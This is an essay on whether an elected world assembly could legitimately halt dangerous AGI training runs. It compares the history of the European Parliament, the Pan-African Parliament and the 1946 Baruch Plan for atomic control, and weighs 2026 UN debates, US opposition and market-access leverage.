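Kymlicka thinks people form a community of fate when they care what happens to one another and want to meet a challenge together, and that facing the same forces isn't enough. The Covid-19 pandemic supports this view. Almost everyone faced the same virus, and new variants could spread from unvaccinated countries, which gave rich countries a reason to cooperate. They still bought most of the early vaccine doses for themselves.

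AGI is a harder case than the virus in one respect, because people disagree about what the danger is. Those who mainly fear losing control of an AI system see a threat to everyone, while those who mainly fear that China will build AGI first divide humanity into allies and rivals and see any halt as an advantage to the other side. An accident that frightened both governments might bring these views closer. Until then, the common danger supports a right to a say but does not create the trust that Miller thinks a demos needs.

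A body with a single task might need less trust. Habermas argued that people can agree to condemn mass killing without sharing much of a political culture. An assembly whose only power was to stop dangerous training runs would have no say over pensions or schools, and its voters would have to follow only one subject.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments with no common demos agreed to let a majority overrule them on one clearly defined matter. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers if two-thirds vote in favour, including majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new limits also bind members that voted against them, though in practice members have preferred to decide by consensus. The precedent is limited, because the members are states and not peoples, and replacing a refrigerant matters less to a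 country than its defence.

Critics could make more of one disadvantage of a narrow task. In a national parliament, a group that loses on taxes may win on housing, which makes the loss easier to accept. An assembly that votes only on training runs cannot offer the losers a win on another issue. If only a few countries can carry out such runs, most members will be voting on restrictions that never apply to them, which may make them careless about the burden those restrictions impose.

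The assembly could reduce the problem by applying the same limit to American and Chinese training runs. Each country would lose some votes and gain from others, and a halt in Texas would be easier to accept if a halt in Beijing was likely to follow. This exchange requires inspections and similar AI capabilities in both countries, but it does not require Americans and Chinese to think of themselves as one people. If one country pulled so far ahead that the assembly only ever voted on its runs, the exchange would end, and its citizens would have much the same complaint as Weiler's Danes.

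## The European Parliament as a test

Campaigners for a UN Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA) want it to start with appointed members and an advisory role, then hold direct elections and eventually make law. The European Parliament has gone through those stages, and it is the only directly elected parliament above the state that makes binding law. Voters also elect most members of the Central American Parliament, but it can only make recommendations. One success doesn't show that the plan would usually work, so the more useful questions are why European governments agreed to each stage and whether other governments would have the same reasons.

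### Why governments gave it power

| Step | What the assembly gained | States that ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel treaty of 1951; first meeting in 1952 | Members from national parliaments, who could question and dismiss the executive | 6 |
| Treaties of 1970 and 1975 | Powers over the budget | 6, then 9 |
| Act of 1976; first vote in June 1979 | Direct elections | 9 |
| Single European Act, signed in 1986 | Cooperation procedure, which made some laws harder to pass against its wishes | 12 |
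| Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992 | Co-decision, a veto over laws in some areas | 12 |
| Lisbon Treaty, in force from 2009 | Co-decision as the normal procedure, with about 45 more areas | 27 |

Every member state had to ratify each change, so any one of them could have stopped it.

The first assembly, called the Common Assembly, came from a worry about unelected officials. In 1950 France proposed a High Authority that would manage the coal and steel industries of the countries that joined and make decisions binding on them. Rittberger (2003), in *Removing conceptual blinders*, reconstructs the negotiations partly from government archives. The leader of the Dutch delegation warned that a group of experts might exercise a kind of dictatorship over national industries. Jean Monnet, the French official behind the plan, realised that governments would not hand over power without some control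 over how the High Authority used it. A German negotiator recalled that the need for control was obvious because all six governments were parliamentary democracies.

Rittberger draws a general explanation from this. When governments hand decisions to an international body, or agree that other governments can outvote them, national parliaments lose control of those decisions. Politicians notice the loss, and those who think of Europe as something like a federal state want a European parliament to make up for it. Others would rather strengthen their national parliaments, and some don't mind the loss as long as the policies work.

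The budget powers fit this explanation well. National parliaments had voted on their countries' contributions to the European Communities, but in 1970 governments began to replace these with revenue that went directly to the Communities, such as customs duties. The European Parliament links its first budget powers to that change in its own history.

Direct elections took longer. The governments had promised them in a treaty of 1957, and the assembly sent a draft plan in 1960, but the governments did not act until a summit in Paris in December 1974. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted regular summits of heads of government, and he accepted the elections, which Italy and the Benelux countries had long wanted, as part of the same bargain. Britain and Denmark were reluctant at first. The elections were held in 1979, 22 years after the treaty.

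Before that vote, according to *In My Day* (Corbett, 2015), ministers had to consult the assembly on only a small range of proposals. They shared more of their power over legislation once they had given up some of their vetoes. In 1986 the twelve governments wanted a single market, which the need for unanimity had delayed, so they agreed to pass many of the laws for it by majority. A minister could now be outvoted, and their national parliament could do nothing about the result. Under the cooperation procedure, the European Parliament could reject such a law, and ministers could then pass it only unanimously. At Maastricht the German government pressed for a stronger Parliament alongside the common currency, and co-decision meant that some laws could not pass without the Parliament's consent.

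Rittberger's explanation is persuasive, although he chose cases where he expected it to do well and describes them as a first check on a new theory. It also leaves out how the Parliament itself helped to increase its power. In a study for the Parliament, Héritier, Moury and colleagues attribute some of that increase to vague treaty provisions, which gave members room to bargain. This supports the UNPA campaigners' expectation that an assembly's members will push for a larger role. But members could do little when governments were unwilling. In 1953 an enlarged Common Assembly passed a draft treaty for a European political community, which governments never ratified (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022).

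European governments wanted an assembly because they were about to give power to an authority whose decisions would bind them, and the same treaty created both. This is a problem for the UNPA campaign, which would attach its assembly to an organisation that mostly makes recommendations, so governments would have lost little power that needed controlling. An assembly set up to oversee AI inspectors with binding powers, roughly as Democracy Without Borders proposes, would be closer to the European case, but governments would still have to accept the inspectors. Even in Europe, the assembly was first elected 27 years after it first met, and it gained its first veto over legislation after about 41 years.

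### An assembly that has stayed advisory

The Pan-African Parliament, which first met in March 2004, is closer to what a UNPA would be at the start. Its members come from national legislatures, and it advises the African Union, whose 55 member states range from stable democracies to military governments. The African Union says the eventual aim is a parliament with full legislative powers and members "elected by universal suffrage".

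The Pan-African Parliament was supposed to gain new powers by 2009, according to Nation's *Kenya pledges to ratify Malabo protocol in push to fortify Pan-African Parliament*. In 2014 heads of state adopted the Malabo Protocol, which would let the Parliament draft model laws for them to approve, but the protocol takes effect only after 28 states ratify it. The Central African Republic was the fifteenth to do so, according to the Parliament's *Central African Republic ratifies the Malabo Protocol*, and the total was still 15 in May 2026. Fortune Charumbira, then the Parliament's president, said that reaching 28 might take more than 50 years or never happen.

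The African rule is easier to satisfy than the European one, which required every state to agree, so the threshold is probably not the main obstacle. *Reimagining PAP From Symbolic to Effective Governance* (2026), an opinion article in The African, blames governments that do not want a continental parliament to scrutinise them. That is plausible, but few governments anywhere want scrutiny. Rittberger's theory suggests a further reason. The African Union makes few decisions that bind its members as the High Authority's did, so national parliaments have lost little power to it. Leaders who ignore their national parliaments also have less reason to want a continental one.

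### What low turnout means

Turnout was about 62% in the first European election in 1979. It then fell at every election, to 42.6% in 2014, while the Parliament gained power. It recovered to 50.66% in 2019 and 50.74% in 2024, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Stock-taking of the European elections 2024* (2025). Turnout in 2024 ranged from 21% in Croatia to 89% in Belgium, where voting is compulsory.

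Some of the fall in turnout came from changes in which countries were voting, though it looks like growing disaffection with Europe. In 2001 the political scientist Mark Franklin pointed to three influences on turnout: whether voting is compulsory, whether a country is holding its first European election, and how soon the next national election is due. Three of the nine member states had compulsory voting in 1979, compared with four of 28 in 2019. After allowing for these influences, Franklin found that turnout had been fairly stable up to 1999.

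Hosli, Kantorowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Turnout in European parliament elections 1979–2019*, extended his analysis to 175 national results. They found that the three influences still mattered but explained less than before, and warned against reading much into EU-wide averages. In Slovakia, for example, more than 90% of those who voted in the 2003 referendum supported joining the EU, but turnout in the country's first European election a year later was only 17%. Franklin (2014), in *Why vote at an election with no apparent purpose?*, thinks it implausible that people in the new member states had become disillusioned within five months of joining.

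Another explanation is that people see little at stake. Political scientists call European elections "second-order" because voters treat them as less important than national ones and often use them to punish their own government. *How is it possible to account for the turnout in European elections?* (Oxford University Press) explains that national parties run the campaigns, so a candidate stands as a French Socialist rather than as a member of a European group. In *The Legacy of Lethargy*, Franklin and Hobolt found that European elections can also lower turnout at later elections, because people may get used to not voting if the first election they can vote in seems unimportant.

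There are signs of change. In 2019 turnout rose in 21 of the 28 member states, and arguments between supporters and opponents of the EU made the election more about European issues.

Direct elections to a UNPA that could only advise would have even less at stake than the European Parliament elections of 1979, and they might accustom people around the world to not voting. An assembly with real power over AGI would interest voters more, and because it dealt with only one subject, parties could not easily campaign on unrelated issues such as pensions. Kenyans, for example, might still use the election to punish their own government. The assembly's members would also be remote from their constituents. The CVCE suggests that turnout in European elections suffers because members of the Parliament represent so many more people than national deputies do. Each has about 625,000 constituents on average,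 while a member of a 700-seat world assembly would have nearly 12 million.

Low turnout has not stopped governments from obeying European laws, because their duty to obey comes from treaties and courts. A world assembly without those would depend much more on its public standing. If half the world's voters had stayed at home, a government could use the low turnout as an excuse to ignore the assembly's order to halt a training run.

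### The German court on unequal votes

On 30 June 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which had set limits on European integration in its Maastricht judgment, ruled that Germany could ratify the Lisbon Treaty. The judges were unanimous on the result, though one disagreed about the reasons, according to the court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009). But they made ratification wait until Germany's parliament had given itself a larger part in European decisions.

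The judges objected mainly that the European Parliament's voters are not equal. Small countries get more seats per person, so each German member represented about 857,000 people under the planned allocation and each Maltese member about 67,000. A Maltese vote therefore counted for about twelve times as much as a German one. The judges said this was acceptable only because the Parliament represents the separate peoples of Europe, and "one man, one vote" applies within a single people. They also thought this inequality meant the Parliament could not choose a government as a national parliament does, because a narrow majority of its members might represent a minority of citizens.

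Part of this argument is circular. Small states would not have joined without extra seats, and the judges then treated those seats as evidence that the Parliament does not represent one people. But their point about majorities is sound, and it would apply more strongly to a world assembly. If every state had two seats and the rest were allocated by population, an Icelander would have about 125 times as much representation as an Indian. The 128 smallest states and a few dozen allies could in principle halt a training run while representing less than a quarter of the world's people.

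Counting votes a second time by population would remove that problem. In the EU's Council, where ministers vote, a law normally needs the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. The judges thought this helped but did not make votes equal. An AGI assembly could require that members voting for a halt represent most of the world's people.

The judgment would also limit how such an assembly could grow. The judges held that Germany may give an international body only specific powers, and may never let the body decide what its powers are. That would rule out an assembly that gradually extended its own powers, as some UNPA supporters hope, but probably not a treaty that let an assembly halt training runs above a stated level of risk. The judges also listed matters on which states must keep enough room for their own decisions, including the use of military force. A government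 could easily claim that its most advanced AI belonged on that list.

### Five conditions that the world lacks

Europe's parliament grew under conditions that do not hold worldwide, although an assembly limited to AGI would not need all of them equally.

The first was a treaty with binding law and a court to apply it. By the mid-1960s the European Court of Justice had ruled that people could rely on Community law in their national courts and that it overrode national law. Governments were used to obeying Community law long before the Parliament had a say in it. An AGI assembly would need an equivalent, because otherwise its vote to halt a training run would only be advice. The court would also have to be fast. In 2015 EU ministers outvoted Hungary and three other states on a plan to share out asylum seekers. Hungary took none, and by the time the Court ruled in 2020 that Hungary had broken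 the law, the plan had expired. A training run can finish in months, so an AGI court would need the power to halt one before hearing the arguments.

The member states were also all democracies when they joined. Spain asked for closer ties in 1962, under Franco's dictatorship, but became a member only in 1986, after holding free elections. The Parliament can tolerate a little backsliding. In 2022 it declared that Hungary was no longer a full democracy, but Hungary has only 21 of the 720 seats. In a world assembly with seats in proportion to population, about three-quarters of the members would come from autocracies. Excluding autocracies would be especially hard in governing AGI, because it would leave out China, one of the two countries that most need to be bound. Inspectors could still work in an autocracy if its government let them in, but an elected assembly would lose much of its claim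 to speak for the people there.

Similar incomes matter less. The six founders were at broadly similar levels of development, but Bulgaria's income per person was about 40% of the EU average when it joined in 2007, and the Parliament kept working. The gap between the United States and Nigeria is far larger, roughly a hundredfold at market exchange rates. That would make it very hard to agree on taxes or on sharing the wealth that AGI might create. But a limit on the risk of a training run doesn't require countries to transfer money to each other, although poorer countries might accept more risk in return for faster growth.

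European states also got an economic reward for joining, chiefly access to a common market. Their attempt to begin with defence failed. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009) recounts that the French National Assembly rejected a treaty for a common European army in 1954, which left economic integration as the way forward. Governments now treat advanced AI as a matter of security, so an AGI assembly would have to start with power over security, which Europeans have never given their Parliament. It could offer most countries access to models or a share of the profits. The United States already has both, but it might want proof that China had stopped its own dangerous training runs.

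Finally, no member was far stronger than the rest. France, West Germany and Italy had populations of similar size in 1951, and West Germany, still partly under Allied control, had much to gain from being treated as an equal. The United States, the strongest power in the West, was outside the arrangement and encouraged the others to cooperate. In an AGI assembly, the United States would have to be a member, and no outside country would be strong enough to encourage it in the same way. Limiting the assembly to AGI makes this condition harder to meet, because two countries are further ahead of the rest in advanced AI than they are in population or trade. Each might accept limits if the other did too, but they could agree to that without giving anyone else a vote.

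## The attempt to put atomic energy under world control, 1945 to 1949

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the technology over to an international authority if the Soviet Union and other countries accepted strict controls. At about the same time a popular movement, best known for Albert Einstein's support, wanted people everywhere to elect the UN's delegates. Both efforts failed, although the proposed authority came much closer to success.

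### An authority to own the dangerous plants

In December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it in January 1946. Its 12 members were the governments then on the Security Council, plus Canada's, and ordinary people had no representatives of their own on it.

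The State Department asked a board of consultants for an American plan. Its plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is now called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after David Lilienthal, who chaired the board, and Dean Acheson, who headed the committee above it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that built the bomb, supplied most of the technical ideas.

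The consultants thought that inspection would not be enough. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so an inspector visiting a national plant has to guess what its owners intend. The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority under the UN to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving harmless work, such as medical research, to individual countries. Any dangerous plant outside the Authority would then break the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

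President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but changed the terms. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the Commission on 14 June, he demanded swift punishment for violations and declared that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

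Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first.

| Plan | Who would run dangerous plants | When the United States would disarm | How violators would be punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal | The Authority | In stages, once the Authority existed | No fixed penalties; warning and a balance of plants would protect other states |
| Baruch | The Authority | After controls were working | Immediate penalties, with no veto |
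| Gromyko | Each state | Within three months of the treaty taking effect | National laws, and the Security Council with its veto |

Gromyko's position on enforcement was slightly stronger than the Americans made it sound. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a July 1946 press report in Papers Past, he told a committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions and that his critics had misread him. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

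In late December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in November 1948, also as a recommendation. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

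### Why the negotiations failed

Historians largely agree that by late 1946 neither government expected a deal and both were negotiating partly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough on its own.

One obstacle to agreement was the order of the steps in Baruch's plan, which began with a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, observed that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and the secrecy of their uranium supplies. The plan required them to give up both while the Americans kept their bombs and could still withdraw. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

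Another obstacle was the conflict between openness and security. Inspectors with enough access to assure the Americans that no secret programme existed would also have learned a great deal about Soviet factories and defences, which Stalin's government thought intolerable. This problem would have remained even if the two sides had trusted each other somewhat more.

The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than Baruch believed. Wallace, Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they chose, even by declaring war, and no Security Council vote could stop them. Abolishing the veto would have made it lawful to punish a great power, but no safer. Similarly, a world assembly's vote to halt a training run would make it lawful to enforce the halt against a great power, but no safer.

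Historians disagree about how sincere the two governments were. Most think Baruch believed in his terms but preferred no agreement to a weaker one, while Shane Maddock suggests the plan may have been a propaganda ploy from the start. Stalin's intentions are harder to judge because researchers have seen less of the Soviet record. David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, describes cables in which Stalin approved, in November 1946, a proposal for permanent international inspection of atomic energy. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway warns that, despite this apparent concession, the cables do not show he thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

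If Gromyko was right, a better American offer would have made little difference. It might still have been worth making, since nobody in Washington in 1946 could be sure of Stalin's intentions, and other governments would have learned more from a Soviet refusal of fairer terms.

American voters also wanted safety without giving up much for it. Zaidi and Dafoe cite polls from the autumn of 1945 in which about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought it would soon get out. Only 17% wanted the Security Council to control the bomb, while 67% wanted the powers simply to agree never to use it.

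### Einstein and the world federalists

Einstein thought governments were wrong to seek treaties before creating a world authority with power to make and enforce law. As long as states relied on weapons for their security, he argued, they would give treaties only lip service. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reports that in 1945 he wanted to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government rather than to the UN or the Soviet Union. From 1946 he chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein*, aimed to teach the public about the danger.

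In October 1947 Albert Einstein proposed three changes to the UN in an open letter, *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947), which appears in The Mahurangi Magazine. He asked that the General Assembly have authority over the Security Council, that it stay in session throughout the crisis, and that the people elect its delegates directly. He wrote that elected delegates could follow their consciences, whereas those appointed by governments had little freedom.

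Einstein also expected the Soviet Union to fear being in a permanent minority, as it was on the Security Council. If it refused to join on equal terms, he wanted the other countries to form a partial world government without it and keep a place open for it. This government would cover at least two-thirds of the world's main industrial and economic areas. The plan was bolder than Falk and Strauss's later idea of starting with 20 or 30 willing states, because Einstein's government would have had real power from the beginning. It would also have looked to Moscow much like an American alliance, even if its founders sincerely denied it. Four leading Soviet scientists replied publicly that world government would be a cover for American domination. The State Department derided Einstein as naive. The UNPA Campaign's *Voices of support* still quotes his letter.

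Einstein's views had organised support. In February 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, which had nearly 50,000 members by the end of the decade. That August, federalists from Europe, America and elsewhere met at Montreux in Switzerland and founded the international movement whose congress approved Rufo Guerreschi's constituent assembly 60 years later. They wanted a world federal government that could make laws for individuals, raise its own taxes, and own and control atomic development. They therefore proposed to put Baruch's Authority under an elected government, which none of the official plans did.

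In June 1949 members of the US House of Representatives introduced a resolution that would have made it a fundamental aim of American foreign policy to develop the UN into a world federation with limited powers to keep the peace. About 111 representatives, roughly a quarter of the House, eventually sponsored it, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, and 21 senators backed a similar text. The State Department did not support the resolution, and neither chamber passed it. The resolution would only have stated an aim, and a treaty to create the federation would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, or 64 of its 96 members, three times as many as had backed the text. Much of the movement's support disappeared after the Korean War began in 1950.

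Some federalists tried to bypass governments. Henry Usborne, a British member of parliament, campaigned for people to elect their own constituent assembly, which was to meet in Geneva in 1950. Tennessee passed a law to elect delegates, but almost no other government did, and the meeting had no claim to represent the world.

The movement's most careful blueprint was *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by Grenville Clark, a lawyer who had helped to organise the 1945 conference in New Hampshire, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor. It proposed revising the UN Charter so that the General Assembly could make binding law on disarmament, with inspectors and a world police force to enforce it. The four most populous countries (China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States) would have 30 members each, and the smallest countries one. National parliaments would choose the members at first,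 and voters would elect them later, much as campaigners for a UN Parliamentary Assembly now suggest.

Under these rules, an American would have had nearly four times as much representation as a Chinese person. But giving the two nuclear rivals equal seats made political sense, because neither would have joined an assembly that gave the other more. Ratification would still have been a problem, because both countries would have had to agree to give up their weapons to an assembly that could easily outvote them.

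### How far the comparison with AGI holds

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is one of many groups that draw lessons from this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do the same and concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it also helps to learn that a policy would not transfer.

The clearest similarity to AI is that one country led and its lead was temporary. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that others could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected a much longer monopoly, and secrecy rules kept others from challenging him with the facts. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. The American lead in AI is narrower, because China already builds advanced models, while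 the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. A proposal that locked in the current ranking of countries would probably meet the same suspicion as Baruch's plan.

People outside the leading country were also at risk without having a say. In March 1946 the US Navy moved 167 people off Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to make room for atomic tests. It exploded two bombs there that July, while the Commission was discussing how to control atomic weapons.

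There were almost no private atomic companies in 1946. The American government owned the bombs, the plants and the secrets, so it could offer to hand them over. It does not own OpenAI's models, and a president who wanted to transfer them to an international authority would need Congress's approval, and probably a great deal of money, to take them from their owners.

The inputs to AI come from several countries. American companies design most of the advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Much of the uranium for the bomb came from the Belgian Congo, but the Congolese, under colonial rule, could not bargain with it. The Dutch government can bargain with the chip-making machines, and has already restricted their export. So some non-Americans have a source of influence over AGI that almost nobody outside the United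 States had over the bomb, though it belongs to a few rich states and not to countries such as Kenya.

Finally, AI is mainly a civilian technology, which weakens the cleverest part of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In 1946 the world had no nuclear power stations, so an international monopoly would have taken little away from ordinary businesses, and a plant outside the monopoly would have been an obvious warning. A large data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. An authority with the sole right to run the riskiest training would still have to inspect everyone else's data centres closely, which the consultants hoped to avoid. Chips emit no radiation, as Hatz notes, and a finished model, unlike uranium, can be copied.

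### Agencies and assemblies

Fear of the bomb made governments seriously consider an international agency. They wrote detailed plans for one, the United States adopted the idea as policy, and 10 of the Commission's 12 members voted for it. But that fear did not lead any great power to propose an elected world assembly. This is the strongest evidence in the episode against expecting an AI scare to produce one, though a single case cannot settle the matter.

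Baruch's Authority would have had more power than Europe's later High Authority for coal and steel, but his plan included no assembly like the one that six parliamentary democracies created for the High Authority. The Soviet government had no democratic parliament to protect, and the Americans were mainly worried about cheating. China would be among the most important members of a future agency for AGI, so pressure for an assembly would have to come from other countries.

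An elected assembly would not have removed the main obstacles in 1946 either. Soviet leaders feared inspectors and a hostile majority, and direct elections would also have required free voting in the Soviet Union. An assembly might have helped them somewhat, since its Indian and Chinese members would have been less likely than the Commission's majority to side with the United States. But the Soviet government intended to build its own bomb, so this would have mattered little to it.

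In 1957 states eventually founded a weaker agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament. Hatz reports the argument that this became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

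The treaty has probably made people in countries without the bomb safer, and they got that protection without electing anyone. Their countries also accepted stricter duties than the countries that endanger them. An AGI agency on the same model might inspect data centres in Kenya more thoroughly than those in Texas, and Kenyans could object only through their government's seat.

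## Whether a world assembly could bind the United States in time

A world assembly could stop an American training run if the United States agreed to obey it, or if other countries could make disobedience worse for the United States than giving up the run. Either would have to happen before companies built AGI. Governments can found an institution quickly when the strongest of them want it, so the time needed depends partly on consent and power.

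### What American consent would take

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by China's state news agency published in Global Times. He promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in", but said the United States would watch it closely.

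The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. The United States was still willing to talk, and agreed with Beijing on a channel for AI incidents that same month. But the objection to "drift" is a problem for campaigners, because they describe a consultative assembly as a first step towards a world parliament. That gives an official who dislikes the parliament a reason to oppose the assembly too.

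Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a later president might think differently. A treaty would then need 67 of the 100 senators' votes. The Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999 and has never approved the UN's main treaty on the law of the sea, although most other countries have joined it. Congress can also approve an international agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did for US membership in the World Trade Organization.

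US membership in a world assembly would not be enough to bind an American company. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not properly told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the ruling would bind American courts only if Congress passed a law to enforce it, and that the president could not make it binding alone. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

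OpenAI could ignore a world assembly's order to halt a training run unless Congress had passed a law making such orders enforceable, and a later Congress could repeal that law.

An American government might still accept outside control of its AI if it feared other countries' AI more than it disliked that control, as the Truman administration did with atomic energy when it backed the Baruch Plan. A serious accident, or proof that China would stop its own training runs in return, could persuade it, but a wish to give people in countries like Kenya a vote almost certainly would not.

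### What China and the UN's leaders want

China's government presents itself as the defender of the UN's role. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes the *Xiong'an Vision*, a Chinese document of October 2026 that calls for regulation centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation for developing countries. According to the Russian technology site CNews, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that "some major powers" were trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony.

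China's support for a system centred on the UN is not support for an elected assembly. Governments decide in such a system, and China's government would speak for all 1.4 billion Chinese. China can also easily call for limits while American opposition prevents them, so nobody knows which inspections it would accept.

António Guterres made a more modest proposal at the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown in November 2026. He asked governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight, comparable tests, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, while national approaches could differ.

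Guterres also said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it. That is close to the all-affected principle, but it gives the voice to countries rather than their citizens. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so another secretary-general will have to persuade governments to start the discussions. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told him in Bridgetown that "the horse has already bolted", and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

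### The vote on the Russian draft

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, where every member state can vote on economic questions, approved a resolution on AI that Russia had drafted. The resolution affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, it also opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries and corporations and excludes military uses (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026).

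The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with support from about 41% of the UN's 193 members. Sputnik reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports 47. The higher figure may be a mistake, since EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution in the same session. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and there was no news of a vote in the first days of that month.

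An earlier vote suggests that the result should not be read as the rest of the world against the United States and its allies. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations.

In November Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States went further, saying the draft favoured some technologies and approaches over others.

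Russia's sponsorship probably reduced support as well. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. A Chinese resolution on AI cooperation had won the support of 140 countries in July 2024, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

The supporters did not fully agree either. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates that the General Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. A world assembly would also have to deal with this funding problem.

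The draft would probably have passed by a wider margin in an assembly with seats in proportion to population. The twelve supporters named in press reports, including China, India, Brazil and Mexico, have about 44% of the world's population. The opponents that EconoTimes names have about 13%, even counting every EU country as a no vote. But V-Dem classifies most of those twelve governments as autocracies, so their votes are poor evidence of what their citizens want.

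Most governments, then, will support UN bodies that study and discuss AI, but fewer will support a text that looks like one side's diplomacy. None of the main speakers asked for an assembly of citizens' representatives, and the resolution would only be a recommendation.

### Market access

Without American consent, outsiders would need another way to make an assembly's decisions matter. Their most obvious leverage is that American companies want foreign customers.

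The European Union already uses this leverage. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

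However, the Act does not cover research and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. The Commission can therefore keep a dangerous model off the European market, but cannot stop a company from training it in Texas.

Some people want market access to depend on how a company behaves everywhere. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that countries should open their markets only to companies that accept its principles. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. In the same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay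 under human control.

How well this would work depends on how many countries take part. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, $7.5 billion of it in the EU. The largest possible fine would be $1.5 billion, and leaving the EU market would cost it $7.5 billion a year in revenue. A company that expected its next model to be worth far more than that might leave. If countries that provided half its revenue acted together, leaving them all would cost it $25 billion a year, and its investors would probably object. Countries other than the United States and China produce more than half of the world's output, so such a coalition is possible in theory.

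The United States can also retaliate. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A small country that depends on American chips and cloud services would find it hard to resist this pressure alone.

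Some governments have mixed feelings about restraining AI. Macron told the General Assembly that France intends to take part in the race to build frontier AI, although he also wants Europe to be able to audit the models it uses. A country with its own AI companies might support a rule that burdens American ones but hesitate over a halt that applied to everyone.

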